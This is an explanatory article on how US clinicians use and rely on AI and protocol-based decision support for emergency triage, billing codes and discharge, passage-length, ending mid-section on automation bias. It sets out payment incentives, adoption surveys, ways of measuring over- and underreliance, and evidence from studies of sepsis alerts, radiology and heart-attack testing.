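# How clinicians rely on AI decision support for triage, coding and discharge

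## Triage, coding and discharge, and the software that advises on them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as warnings about drug interactions. In the United States it now also advises on how urgently a patient needs care (triage), which billing codes the visit supports (coding), and when the patient leaves and where they go (discharge). In most cases the software makes a recommendation and a person decides. A nurse can choose a different urgency level, a coder can remove a suggested code, and a physician can keep a patient for another night. Acting against the recommendation is usually called an override.

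People who study these tools disagree about what goes wrong. Some think clinicians reject too much good advice, and others think they accept too much bad advice. A third group thinks the clinician's opinion of the software hardly matters because payment and management determine the outcome, and a fourth would rather trust a written protocol than any algorithm. These views are hard to judge without knowing who makes each decision and who gains or loses money from it. The easiest way to see that is to follow one patient.

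### One patient, from the door to the bill

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with a fever, a cough and some shortness of breath. The triage nurse sees her first and has a few minutes to grade her urgency. In the United States, the nurse almost certainly uses the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments used it in 2019.

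Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) describe the index's four-step written procedure in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. If so, the level is 1. If not, the nurse looks for a high-risk situation, such as new confusion or severe pain or distress, which means level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as laboratory tests, X-rays, intravenous drugs and a specialist's opinion. No resources means level 5 and one means level 4. If the patient will need two or more, the nurse checks the vital signs before settling on level 3, and considers level 2 if they are abnormal. The limits given in *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* are a heart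 rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

The woman with the cough is alert and in no great distress. She will need blood tests, a chest X-ray and probably intravenous antibiotics, which would put her at level 3. But her heart rate is 104 and she is taking 22 breaths a minute, so the protocol requires the nurse to consider level 2. Whether to move her up is left to the nurse's judgment.

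In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe how triage level usually determines where patients go. The most urgent go straight to evaluation, the least urgent go to a fast track where they may not need a bed, and those in the middle wait. Most patients are in that middle group. In the 14 emergency departments that Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, about 52% of some 259,000 visits were level 3. The Emergency Severity Index, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, sets no target for how long a patient at each level may wait.

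The Emergency Nurses Association puts nurses' accuracy with the tool, which is used in nearly every American emergency department, at only 59%. The two studies it cites come from Switzerland (the one by Jordi and colleagues) and the United Arab Emirates, so the figure is a weak guide to American nurses' accuracy. The association also reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to grade patients by the number of free beds rather than by their condition. The 2023 edition dropped wording about whether a patient can wait, to keep the bed count out of the judgment.

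The emergency physician then examines the woman, reads the X-ray and decides whether to send her home, admit her or keep her under observation. In the departments that Kashiouris and colleagues studied, about 77% of visits ended with the patient going home, 12% with admission and 8% with observation. A patient under observation may have the same kind of bed and the same nurses as an admitted patient, but the hospital bills for her as an outpatient. Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, generally pays for an inpatient stay when the physician expects it to cross two midnights. The physician's forecast of how long the patient will be ill therefore also affects payment, even if the physician doesn't think of it that way.

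Suppose the physician admits her with pneumonia. On the ward, a hospital physician leads her treatment and decides when she is medically ready to leave. A case manager, usually a nurse or a social worker, plans where she will go: home, home with a visiting nurse, a rehabilitation unit or a nursing facility. All but the first count as post-acute care. Nursing facilities need notice and private insurers often want to approve the transfer in advance, so the case manager cannot wait for the physician's final decision. Instead, the case manager uses an expected discharge date, sometimes set on the first day, when phoning facilities, the family and the insurer. By the time the physician signs the discharge order, many arrangements are already based on a particular date.

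Coding comes last. In the traditional sequence described in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the clinician writes up the visit. A medical coder then reads the record and assigns the diagnoses and services standard codes, which go on the insurance claim. The coder may not add a diagnosis that the physician left out, even if it looks obvious from the test results. She has to send the physician a question and wait for an answer, so the physician's wording greatly affects the bill.

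### What the codes are worth, and to whom

At least two bills follow the woman home, one from the physicians for their own work and one from the hospital for everything else.

The physician's bill depends on the visit level, a grade of how complex the visit was. Emergency visits have five levels, with 5 the most complex, whereas on the triage scale 1 is the most urgent. The visit level depends on how serious the problems were, how much information the physician had to weigh and how risky the treatment was. Each level carries a number of relative value units (RVUs), the unit in which American payers measure physician work. Medicare multiplies the units by a dollar amount to set its payment, and many employers use the same count to set physicians' pay. A patient can properly be level 3 at triage and level 5 on the bill, because the nurse grades urgency on arrival and the visit level measures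 the work that came after.

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, based on its diagnosis-related group (DRG). The main diagnosis and any surgery determine the broad category, and recorded complications and other illnesses then place the stay in a higher- or lower-paying group within it. Medicare multiplies the hospital's base rate by the group's weight to get the payment. With invented round numbers, a base rate of $7,000 and a weight of 0.8 for plain pneumonia give $5,600. If the physician also documents acute respiratory failure, the weight might be 1.3 and the payment $9,100. The $3,500 difference for the same patient depends on a clinical judgment about whether her breathing was bad enough to count as respiratory failure.

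Her diagnoses may also affect how much Medicare pays her health plan. Many older Americans belong to Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans that receive a fixed monthly sum from Medicare for each member. Medicare adjusts that sum for how ill the member is, which is called risk adjustment. Each member has a risk score based on age and similar facts and on the serious diagnoses that clinicians recorded in the previous year. For example, if the base payment were $1,000 a month, a plan would receive $12,000 a year for a member with a score of 1.0 and $15,600 for a member with a score of 1.3. Her pneumonia may add nothing to her score, but the heart failure that the physician lists below it may add a good deal if a clinician records it again every year.

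Coding intensity is how severe or complex the billed codes make a group of patients appear. It can rise because patients are sicker, because physicians document more of the conditions that were already present, or because of upcoding, which means billing a higher code than the care supports. Downcoding means that a payer reduces a code on a claim. Which parties want higher or lower codes depends on the form of payment.

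| Form of payment | A longer stay | A higher code |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service (a price for each service) | The provider has more to bill, and the payer bears the cost | The provider earns more for the same visit |
| Fixed payment per stay (DRG) | The hospital bears the cost of the extra days | The hospital earns more for the same stay |
| Fixed payment per member (Medicare Advantage) | The plan bears the cost wherever it pays by the day | The plan earns more next year if the code raises the risk score, but pays more now if the code raises a provider's bill |

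There are exceptions. Medicare adds money for extremely expensive stays, for example, and some private insurers pay hospitals by the day. More importantly, one patient can fall under several forms of payment at once. Suppose the woman belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan that pays the hospital a fixed sum for the stay and pays nursing facilities by the day. The hospital does best financially if she leaves early, and a nursing facility will take her before she could manage at home. The plan owes the hospital the same sum either way, so an early discharge saves it nothing, and every day in the nursing facility costs it money. The hospital and the plan therefore favor different destinations for her, and the case manager has to deal with both. Programs such as nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care, apply to this stage of her illness.

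The hospital also has a financial interest in making room for the next patient. Levin and colleagues found that three emergency departments took in an average of $1,698 per visit, against an estimated cost of $1,600. They assume that 70% of the cost is fixed, because the department has to stay open all night however many patients come, and that only 20% (about $320) goes on supplies and drugs that rise with each visit. If so, a full department gains far more from fitting in an extra patient than the average margin of $98 suggests. The cost shares are assumptions, and the authors include staff of the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. Still, whatever the exact shares, an occupied bed cannot bring in revenue from a patient in the waiting room.

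### Four kinds of tool

The term "AI" is too broad to be useful here, and some of the most influential advice in a hospital doesn't come from AI. It helps to sort the tools by their inputs, their outputs and when the outputs appear.

| Tool | Input | Output | Place in the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | A few stated findings that staff can check themselves | A level, a score or an instruction | At the decision, for instance at the triage desk |
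| Predictive model | Data fields from the record, such as age, vital signs and diagnoses | A probability, often with a recommendation | At triage, or in the background during a stay |
| Large language model (LLM) | Text, such as notes, test reports or a typed question | Text, such as possible diagnoses, a discharge summary or proposed codes | When a clinician asks, or when a document is due |
| Ambient scribe | The sound of the consultation | A draft note, sometimes with codes | During the consultation and just after it |

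A protocol, such as the Emergency Severity Index, is a written rule or score that specifies what staff should do for every patient who meets stated conditions. A nurse can work through the index on paper, and anyone can see afterwards which step led to which triage level.

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning program that estimates the probability of an outcome from patient data. One example is the triage system that Levin and colleagues describe. TriageGO is a commercial product of this type. The system uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where to send them next, and that the hospital will admit the patient. If either of the first two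 probabilities passes a threshold, the system recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short plain-language explanation, and the nurse may accept or reject it.

Under the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse sets a stable patient's level by how many kinds of resource the patient will need, whereas the model bases it on how likely the patient is to be admitted. A patient who needs an X-ray and blood tests and then goes home is a 3 under the index but could correctly be a 4 under the model. Some disagreements between nurse and software are therefore not mistakes on either side, which makes errors harder to count.

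LLMs are AI systems that read and write text. In a hospital they can suggest diagnoses, summarize a chart, draft a discharge summary or propose codes. According to the GAO, tools that suggest codes for a human coder to review are widely used, and newer ones can assign codes without a coder.

An ambient scribe usually has an LLM inside it and differs from other LLM tools in its input and timing. In the standard arrangement, described in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the tool records the conversation between patient and clinician, with consent, and drafts a note that the clinician reviews, edits and signs. The draft is in effect a recommendation about what to put on the record, and the coder works from the record. The GAO points out that some of these tools may not keep the recording or the transcript, in which case nobody can later compare the note with what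 the patient said. People disagree about whether scribes raise bills and whether they should.

### How many hospitals and clinicians use them

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. About 81% reported using some kind of AI, and 77% reported using generative AI, which includes LLMs and ambient scribes. A year earlier, the figure for generative AI was 31.5%, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) by the same researchers, who then expected about half of hospitals to have it by the end of 2025. For predictive AI, the 2026 article gives 66% in the text and 69% in a table.

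Among hospitals, 73% reported ambient documentation, 70% predictions of how inpatients would fare, 54% clinical decision support, 45% billing codes suggested from the chart and 34% discharge summaries. The list of 16 uses did not include triage, so these figures don't measure how common triage models are.

A hospital that reports having a tool may use it on every ward or may be trying it out in one clinic. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) used the customer lists of Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, and found that 62.6% of 2,784 hospitals on Epic had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025. But it counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had bought a scribe, even if the system was still installing it.

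In the 14 emergency departments that Kashiouris and colleagues studied, use of an ambient scribe was voluntary. About half of the clinicians (166 of 329) used it, and they used it in 8.6% of 315,242 notes. The share of notes is low partly because the count starts in May 2024, while most clinicians only got access in March 2025. Even so, the share of clinicians and the share of notes give very different impressions of how much the departments used the scribe.

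The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) says in its summary that 81% of physicians currently use AI, but its chart shows that 72% use at least one application and another 9% are not sure what their practice offers. Some 39% use AI to summarize research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 17% use it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey covers only physicians, not the triage nurses, coders and case managers who make many of the decisions about triage, coding and discharge.

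### Measuring reliance

Usage figures only count who has a tool open, so they cannot show whether anyone is better off for it. To judge that, we need the clinician's first judgment, the advice and the final decision, recorded in that order, as well as the right answer.

When the first judgment and the advice are both right, the advice changes nothing. When both are wrong it cannot rescue the clinician either. The informative cases are the ones where exactly one of them is right. If the clinician was wrong, the advice was right and she kept to her own view, that is underreliance. If she was right, the advice was wrong and she gave way, that is overreliance. Two measures follow:

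- Switching rightly: among cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice, the share in which the clinician switches to the advice.
- Standing firm: among cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice, the share in which the clinician keeps her own answer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues: how often physicians who start with a wrong answer switch to the LLM's right one, and how often physicians who start with a right answer keep it when the LLM is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. They switched correctly in 64.3% of the relevant cases and kept their right answer in 64.6%. Accuracy rose from 70.8%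 to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers changed to wrong ones. The 64.6% figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 51% to 78%, because the LLM was seldom wrong when the physician was right. The questions were also multiple choice with an answer key, which clinicians don't have when they see patients.

In an invented example, a clinician makes 100 decisions, forming a first judgment and receiving a piece of advice for each.

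| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment right | 60 | 10 |
| First judgment wrong | 20 | 10 |

On her own she gets 70 right. There are 20 cases where the advice could save her, and if she switches rightly in 65% of them she gains 13. There are 10 where it could mislead her, and if she stands firm in 60% of them she keeps 6 and loses 4. Her final score is 70 + 13 − 4 = 79. In general:

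final accuracy = first accuracy + (share of cases where only the advice is right × rate of switching rightly) − (share of cases where only the clinician is right × (1 − rate of standing firm))

The advice clearly helped her, but she still did slightly worse than the advice alone, which was right 60 + 20 = 80 times. If she had always followed it, she would have gained a point but been wrong in every case where only she knew better. With perfect reliance she would have scored 90 at most, since neither she nor the software had the answer in the last 10 cases.

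Suppose each decision is between two options, such as admitting a patient or sending them home, so that the clinician and the software give the same answer whenever both are wrong. Her own judgement matched the advice in 70 cases before she saw it. After seeing it, she switched to it in 17 more, rightly in 13 and wrongly in 4, so she ended up agreeing with it 87% of the time. Judging by that rate, she seems to trust the software and use it well.

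But a second clinician could reach 87% agreement by switching in all 10 cases where the advice is wrong and in only 7 of the 20 where it is right. His accuracy would be 67%, lower than without the advice. A third could switch in 17 of the 20 cases where the advice is right and in none where it is wrong, and his accuracy would be 87%. All three clinicians have the same agreement rate, but their accuracy differs by as much as 20 points. Most of that agreement existed before the software gave any advice, and the rate does not distinguish switches to correct advice from switches to wrong advice.

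This matters in practice because agreement is the easiest thing for a hospital to measure. The computer log holds the recommendation and the final choice, so a manager can calculate an agreement rate or an override rate, which is 100% minus the agreement rate. The log usually doesn't record what the nurse thought before she saw the recommendation. Chanda and colleagues could calculate their two measures only because they made every physician commit to an answer first, and few emergency departments have time to ask for that.

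## The case that clinicians reject too much good advice

People who hold this view argue that a statistical formula usually predicts patients' outcomes at least as well as an experienced clinician given the same facts. Clinicians who routinely override a good formula therefore make less accurate predictions, which in a hospital means missed heart attacks, late antibiotics and expensive tests for people who don't need them. On this view, clinicians should defer much more often and override the software only in the rare case when they have information about the patient that it lacks.

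### Clinical against statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the argument in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered about 20 studies in which people and a statistical rule predicted the same outcome, such as success in training, recovery from mental illness or a return to crime after parole. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the people. Many of the rules were crude, but a rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a tired person may not.

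Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, and anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But clinicians may think they have found such an exception far more often than they really have.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly beat the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) found that formulas had a similar advantage of 13% for predictions about mental health.

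That is a real but modest advantage, and a large share of the studies were close to ties. Most of them also compared a formula with a clinician working alone. A hospital needs to know how a clinician does after seeing the formula's answer, with the patient in front of her and the power to say no. (Researchers have since run the older kind of contest between triage nurses and a model that predicts admission.)

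Some of the evidence on overriding comes from retail. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of the software's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.77%. One explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. But the same merchants raised profits when they overrode forecasts for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the software had little sales history to work from.

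### Missed heart attacks and wasted tests

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015 to study how physicians chose which patients to test for a newly blocked heart artery. Physicians tested either with a stress test or by passing an instrument into the arteries. The researchers trained an algorithm on up to 16,405 facts about each patient, all available on arrival, to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. The physicians never saw its predictions, so they had no advice to reject. The study is evidence about how much good advice could help.

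It is hard to judge the physicians against the algorithm because a test result exists only for patients whom a physician decided to test, which economists call the selective labels problem. Suppose the algorithm rates a woman as high-risk and her physician doesn't test her. The physician may have missed a heart attack, or may have seen something reassuring in her electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), which the algorithm didn't have.

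Physicians at this hospital knew things that the algorithm didn't. Taken at face value, its predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among untested high-risk patients, in a sample where actual testing had found 266. When the researchers added ECG data, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had such data. Counting every disagreement with the algorithm as a physician's error would therefore have been badly wrong.

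Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the algorithm only to pick out groups of patients, then looked at what had happened to them. For tested patients, they checked how often the test led to treatment. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which looks like decent value by American standards. But about 62% of the tests, all in patients with low predicted risk, exceeded a common cutoff of $150,000 per life-year. As a group, those tests cost $265,114.

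The researchers counted deaths and serious heart problems among untested patients over the next 30 days. The rate was 1.1% overall, below the 2% at which clinical guidelines call for considering a test, but 8.3% in the top two of ten risk groups. In many of these cases, physicians seem not to have considered a heart problem at all, rather than recognizing the danger and judging the patient too frail for treatment. A physician with even a slight suspicion of a heart attack orders an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, yet among the highest-risk untested patients who never had an ECG, the rate was still 4.3%.

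The researchers also compared shifts with more and less testing, since patients don't choose which triage team is on duty. The extra testing made no detectable difference to the health of patients in general. But for those in the highest-risk fifth, arriving on the highest-testing shifts rather than the lowest reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

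That effect is suspiciously large. In one of the paper's examples, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest. Three extra tests per 100 patients could hardly prevent two or three deaths. The result is easier to believe given another estimate in the paper, which has a much wider gap, with 32% of high-risk patients tested on the top quarter of shifts against an average of 18%. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, and the heart problems among untested patients are better evidence of missed cases than this effect is.

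This study is the strongest support for the view in emergency medicine because it finds that physicians both ordered unnecessary tests and left high-risk patients untested. A financial incentive to test could explain the first error but not the second. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think physicians work with too simple a picture of risk, because a model with 49 variables best matched the physicians' choices, while one with 224 best predicted the test results. Physicians also gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. The researchers found both errors again in national Medicare claims covering 4.4 million visits, though those data lacked ECGs and laboratory results.

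A physician may have little chance to discover such mistakes. If she sends a man home and he has a heart attack ten days later in another city, she will probably never hear of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on a decision-maker who learns the outcome only when she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy. Even if she is perfectly rational, she can fail to learn how accurate the machine is and overrule it indefinitely.

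### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. For some readings, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimates based only on the X-ray, or both.

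To avoid the selective labels problem, the researchers had five experienced chest radiologists assess all 324 patients and used their average opinion as the answer key. Every case therefore has an answer, even if a physician chose not to investigate it. But "accuracy" in this study means agreement with a panel of experts, who could all be wrong.

By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better to copy it. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. Their estimates moved toward the AI's, but not very far.

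The researchers measured this with log-odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and taking logarithms allows separate pieces of evidence to be added together. Their best-fitting model was roughly:

final log-odds = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by ten. Giving both sources full weight would raise her estimate to 71%. With the estimated weights, it rises to about 35%.

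The radiologists also made a second error, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both are based on the same image. If a shadow on the lung has already worried a radiologist, an AI prediction based on that shadow is partly redundant, and she should give it less weight. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI's prediction cannot by itself make a radiologist do worse than if she had not seen it, but this double counting can. In the experiment, confident predictions that an abnormality was absent helped, uncertain predictions did harm, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

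The study therefore supports the complaint about rejected advice better than it supports the usual remedy of telling clinicians to trust the AI more. That could make things worse in the cases where radiologists already adjust their assessments in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Hostility to AI was not an obvious cause of the mistakes. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools in radiology before, all of them saw 50 worked examples from this tool, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

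### Physicians who did change their minds

In Chile, a computer message quite easily swayed physicians. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022) studied an insurer that covers about 2.6 million workers for workplace accidents. When a worker comes to one of its 82 clinics, a physician decides whether the injury is work-related. If it is, the insurer pays for treatment and lost wages. A committee that includes the clinic's head physician and an administrative manager reviews decisions from the previous day and can reverse them.

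In November 2019 the insurer added a pop-up message in 25 randomly chosen clinics. The message warned that a case was probably ineligible when a physician entered a diagnosis that the insurer's physicians had seldom covered. The other clinics got the message in February 2020. Comparing the two groups before and during the trial, the researchers found that the message lowered approvals for the flagged diagnoses by 3.9 percentage points, from a base of about 35%. Reversals by the committee fell by 1.9 points, from a base of about 3%.

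Alé-Chilet and colleagues treat the fall in reversals as an improvement in the physicians' decisions, which would mean that the physicians needed the advice and it worked. But the committee belongs to the insurer and almost never turns a refusal into an approval, so reversals could also fall because physicians approved fewer claims. For every 100 visits with a flagged diagnosis, physicians approved about four fewer claims and the committee reversed about two fewer decisions. If the committee otherwise behaved as before, roughly half of the lost approvals would have survived review. Both estimates are imprecise, but some workers may have lost coverage that the insurer's own reviewers would have let them keep.

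The physicians who had worked there longest reacted most to the message, along with those who had been most generous to patients. If the message had mainly supplied information, new physicians should have reacted most, since they knew least about the insurer's past decisions. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that the message worked partly by changing physicians' preferences, for instance by making it more uncomfortable to depart from the norm. The study is poor evidence that clinicians are stubborn, because they followed advice on a question of insurance when their employer put it on the screen. But this does not establish that the advice was good.

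### The sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics can save the patient, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses, so detecting sepsis seemed an ideal use for software that continuously monitors patient records. Epic offered a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis to hospitals using its electronic records, and hundreds adopted it.

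Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At the alert threshold they used, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It identified 183 septic patients whom clinicians had been slow to treat, or 7% of all those with sepsis. But only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so physicians who ignored the alerts would have been right most of the time, and it would have been a mistake to criticize them for it.

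A year later, two studies of TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, revived the case for following alerts. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reported that the system flagged 82% of sepsis cases at five hospitals. Clinicians looked at 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they looked at. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes After Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 septic patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Some of the researchers had a financial interest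 in the company that sells the system.

This may overstate the number of lives lost because clinicians responded slowly. The alerts went out for both groups of patients, and nobody assigned the prompt confirmations at random. Clinicians can confirm an obvious case at once, but a puzzling one takes longer to recognize and treat, with or without an alert. Clinicians on a quiet shift also have more time to respond to the alert and to notice that a patient is getting worse.

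An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 septic patients trigger an alert that has no effect on their care. On quiet shifts, clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 80 of 100 patients, and 10% of patients die. On busy shifts, they promptly confirm it for 40 of 100, and 20% die. Overall, 16 of the 120 patients with prompt confirmation die (13.3%), compared with 14 of the other 80 (17.5%). The useless alert appears to save about four lives per 100 patients. Adjusting for how ill patients were on arrival wouldn't remove the difference, because it comes from how busy the shift was.

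The same weakness affects *Choosing Wisely Clinical Decision Support Adherence and Associated Inpatient Outcomes* (2018), a study of alerts against low-value tests and treatments at Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. The researchers compared stays in which clinicians followed every alert with stays in which they followed none. The second group made up 94% of the 26,424 stays, cost 7.3% more and had 29% higher odds of complications. Its patients were also sicker, and the statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. The researchers, two of whom worked for the health-services company Optum, said they could not establish cause.

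Better evidence comes from comparing patients whose clinicians receive alerts with similar patients whose clinicians don't, regardless of who responds to the alerts. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (2022), a small randomized trial of Epic's model in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues sent alerts to physicians and pharmacists for some patients and withheld them for others. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. This was a useful gain from a model that had done poorly in Michigan, and having a pharmacist watch for the alerts may have contributed to it. In *Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival* (2024), Boussina and colleagues reported a drop of 1.9 percentage points in deaths from sepsis after two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego introduced a newer deep-learning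 model. But the study compared periods before and after the model was introduced, and other things may also have changed.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), the largest of these trials, tested a much simpler tool, an alert based on a short bedside score of breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Arabi and colleagues switched it on in random order across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. The relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15%. So a sepsis alert can save lives, but this result isn't evidence for complex software, and it doesn't show how often clinicians should have rejected the alert.

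Epic has rebuilt its sepsis model. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that the company had changed the definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A physician who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on those orders can be correct but too late to be useful. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the original model did little better than chance when they counted only the predictions it made before clinicians began to act.

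### False alerts and the override rate

The main objection to this case is that many overrides are correct. When a condition is uncommon, even a fairly good model produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of those without it (its specificity). It would flag 30 of the 50 septic patients and 95 of the other 950, so 95 of its 125 alerts, or 76%, would be false.

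Two clinicians could each dismiss 76% of these alerts, and one could be right every time while the other dismisses all 30 true alerts and follows only false ones.

Supporters of the software can fairly reply that a clinician who closes every alert unread will be right 76% of the time in this example, without having judged any of them. A clinician who gets three false alerts for every true one may stop reading them, as clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, did with some of an LLM's warnings. This is alert fatigue, in which people get so many false or irrelevant alerts that they pay less attention to all of them, including the ones that matter. Sending clinicians fewer and better alerts would probably help more than reminding them to comply. Some dismissals of true alerts also do no harm, because the physician has already ordered the antibiotics.

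An override rate is easier to interpret when a hospital also knows what share of its alerts are false. In the example, 95 of the 125 alerts are false. If clinicians dismiss 115 alerts (92%), they must be dismissing at least 20 true ones. If they dismiss only 50 (40%), they must be acting on at least 45 false ones. So neither a high rate nor a low one is reassuring by itself. To find the share of false alerts, the hospital has to learn what happened to the patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed, including any who went home and fell ill elsewhere.

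## The case that clinicians accept too much bad advice

People who hold this view think a clinician is a poor safeguard against software errors. She is busy, and the software's answers are fluent, confidently worded and mostly right, so she gradually stops checking them. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. If it is common, leaving the final decision to a clinician protects patients much less than it seems to. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, has warned that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

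On this view, expertise only partly protects clinicians from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but they still graded only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. Part of each gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave.

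### Why people accept a wrong answer

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with a cough and shortness of breath. An LLM suggests pneumonia, but he has a blood clot in his lung. His physician could accept the wrong diagnosis for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

A clinician who sees a plausible diagnosis on the screen may stop looking for others. Without the software's suggestion, she might have asked about recent long flights and ordered a scan for clots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained automation bias in terms of attention. People have a limited amount of attention, and they give less of it to a machine that seems reliable. This is often sensible, because if the software is right 19 times out of 20, then 19 out of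 20 checks find nothing.

As software improves, its remaining errors can become harder to catch, a risk that *First, do NOHARM* (2025) raises about medical LLMs. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and its users catch 6 of the errors. A better tool is wrong in 5, but its users trust it more and catch only 1, so four errors get through either way. People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

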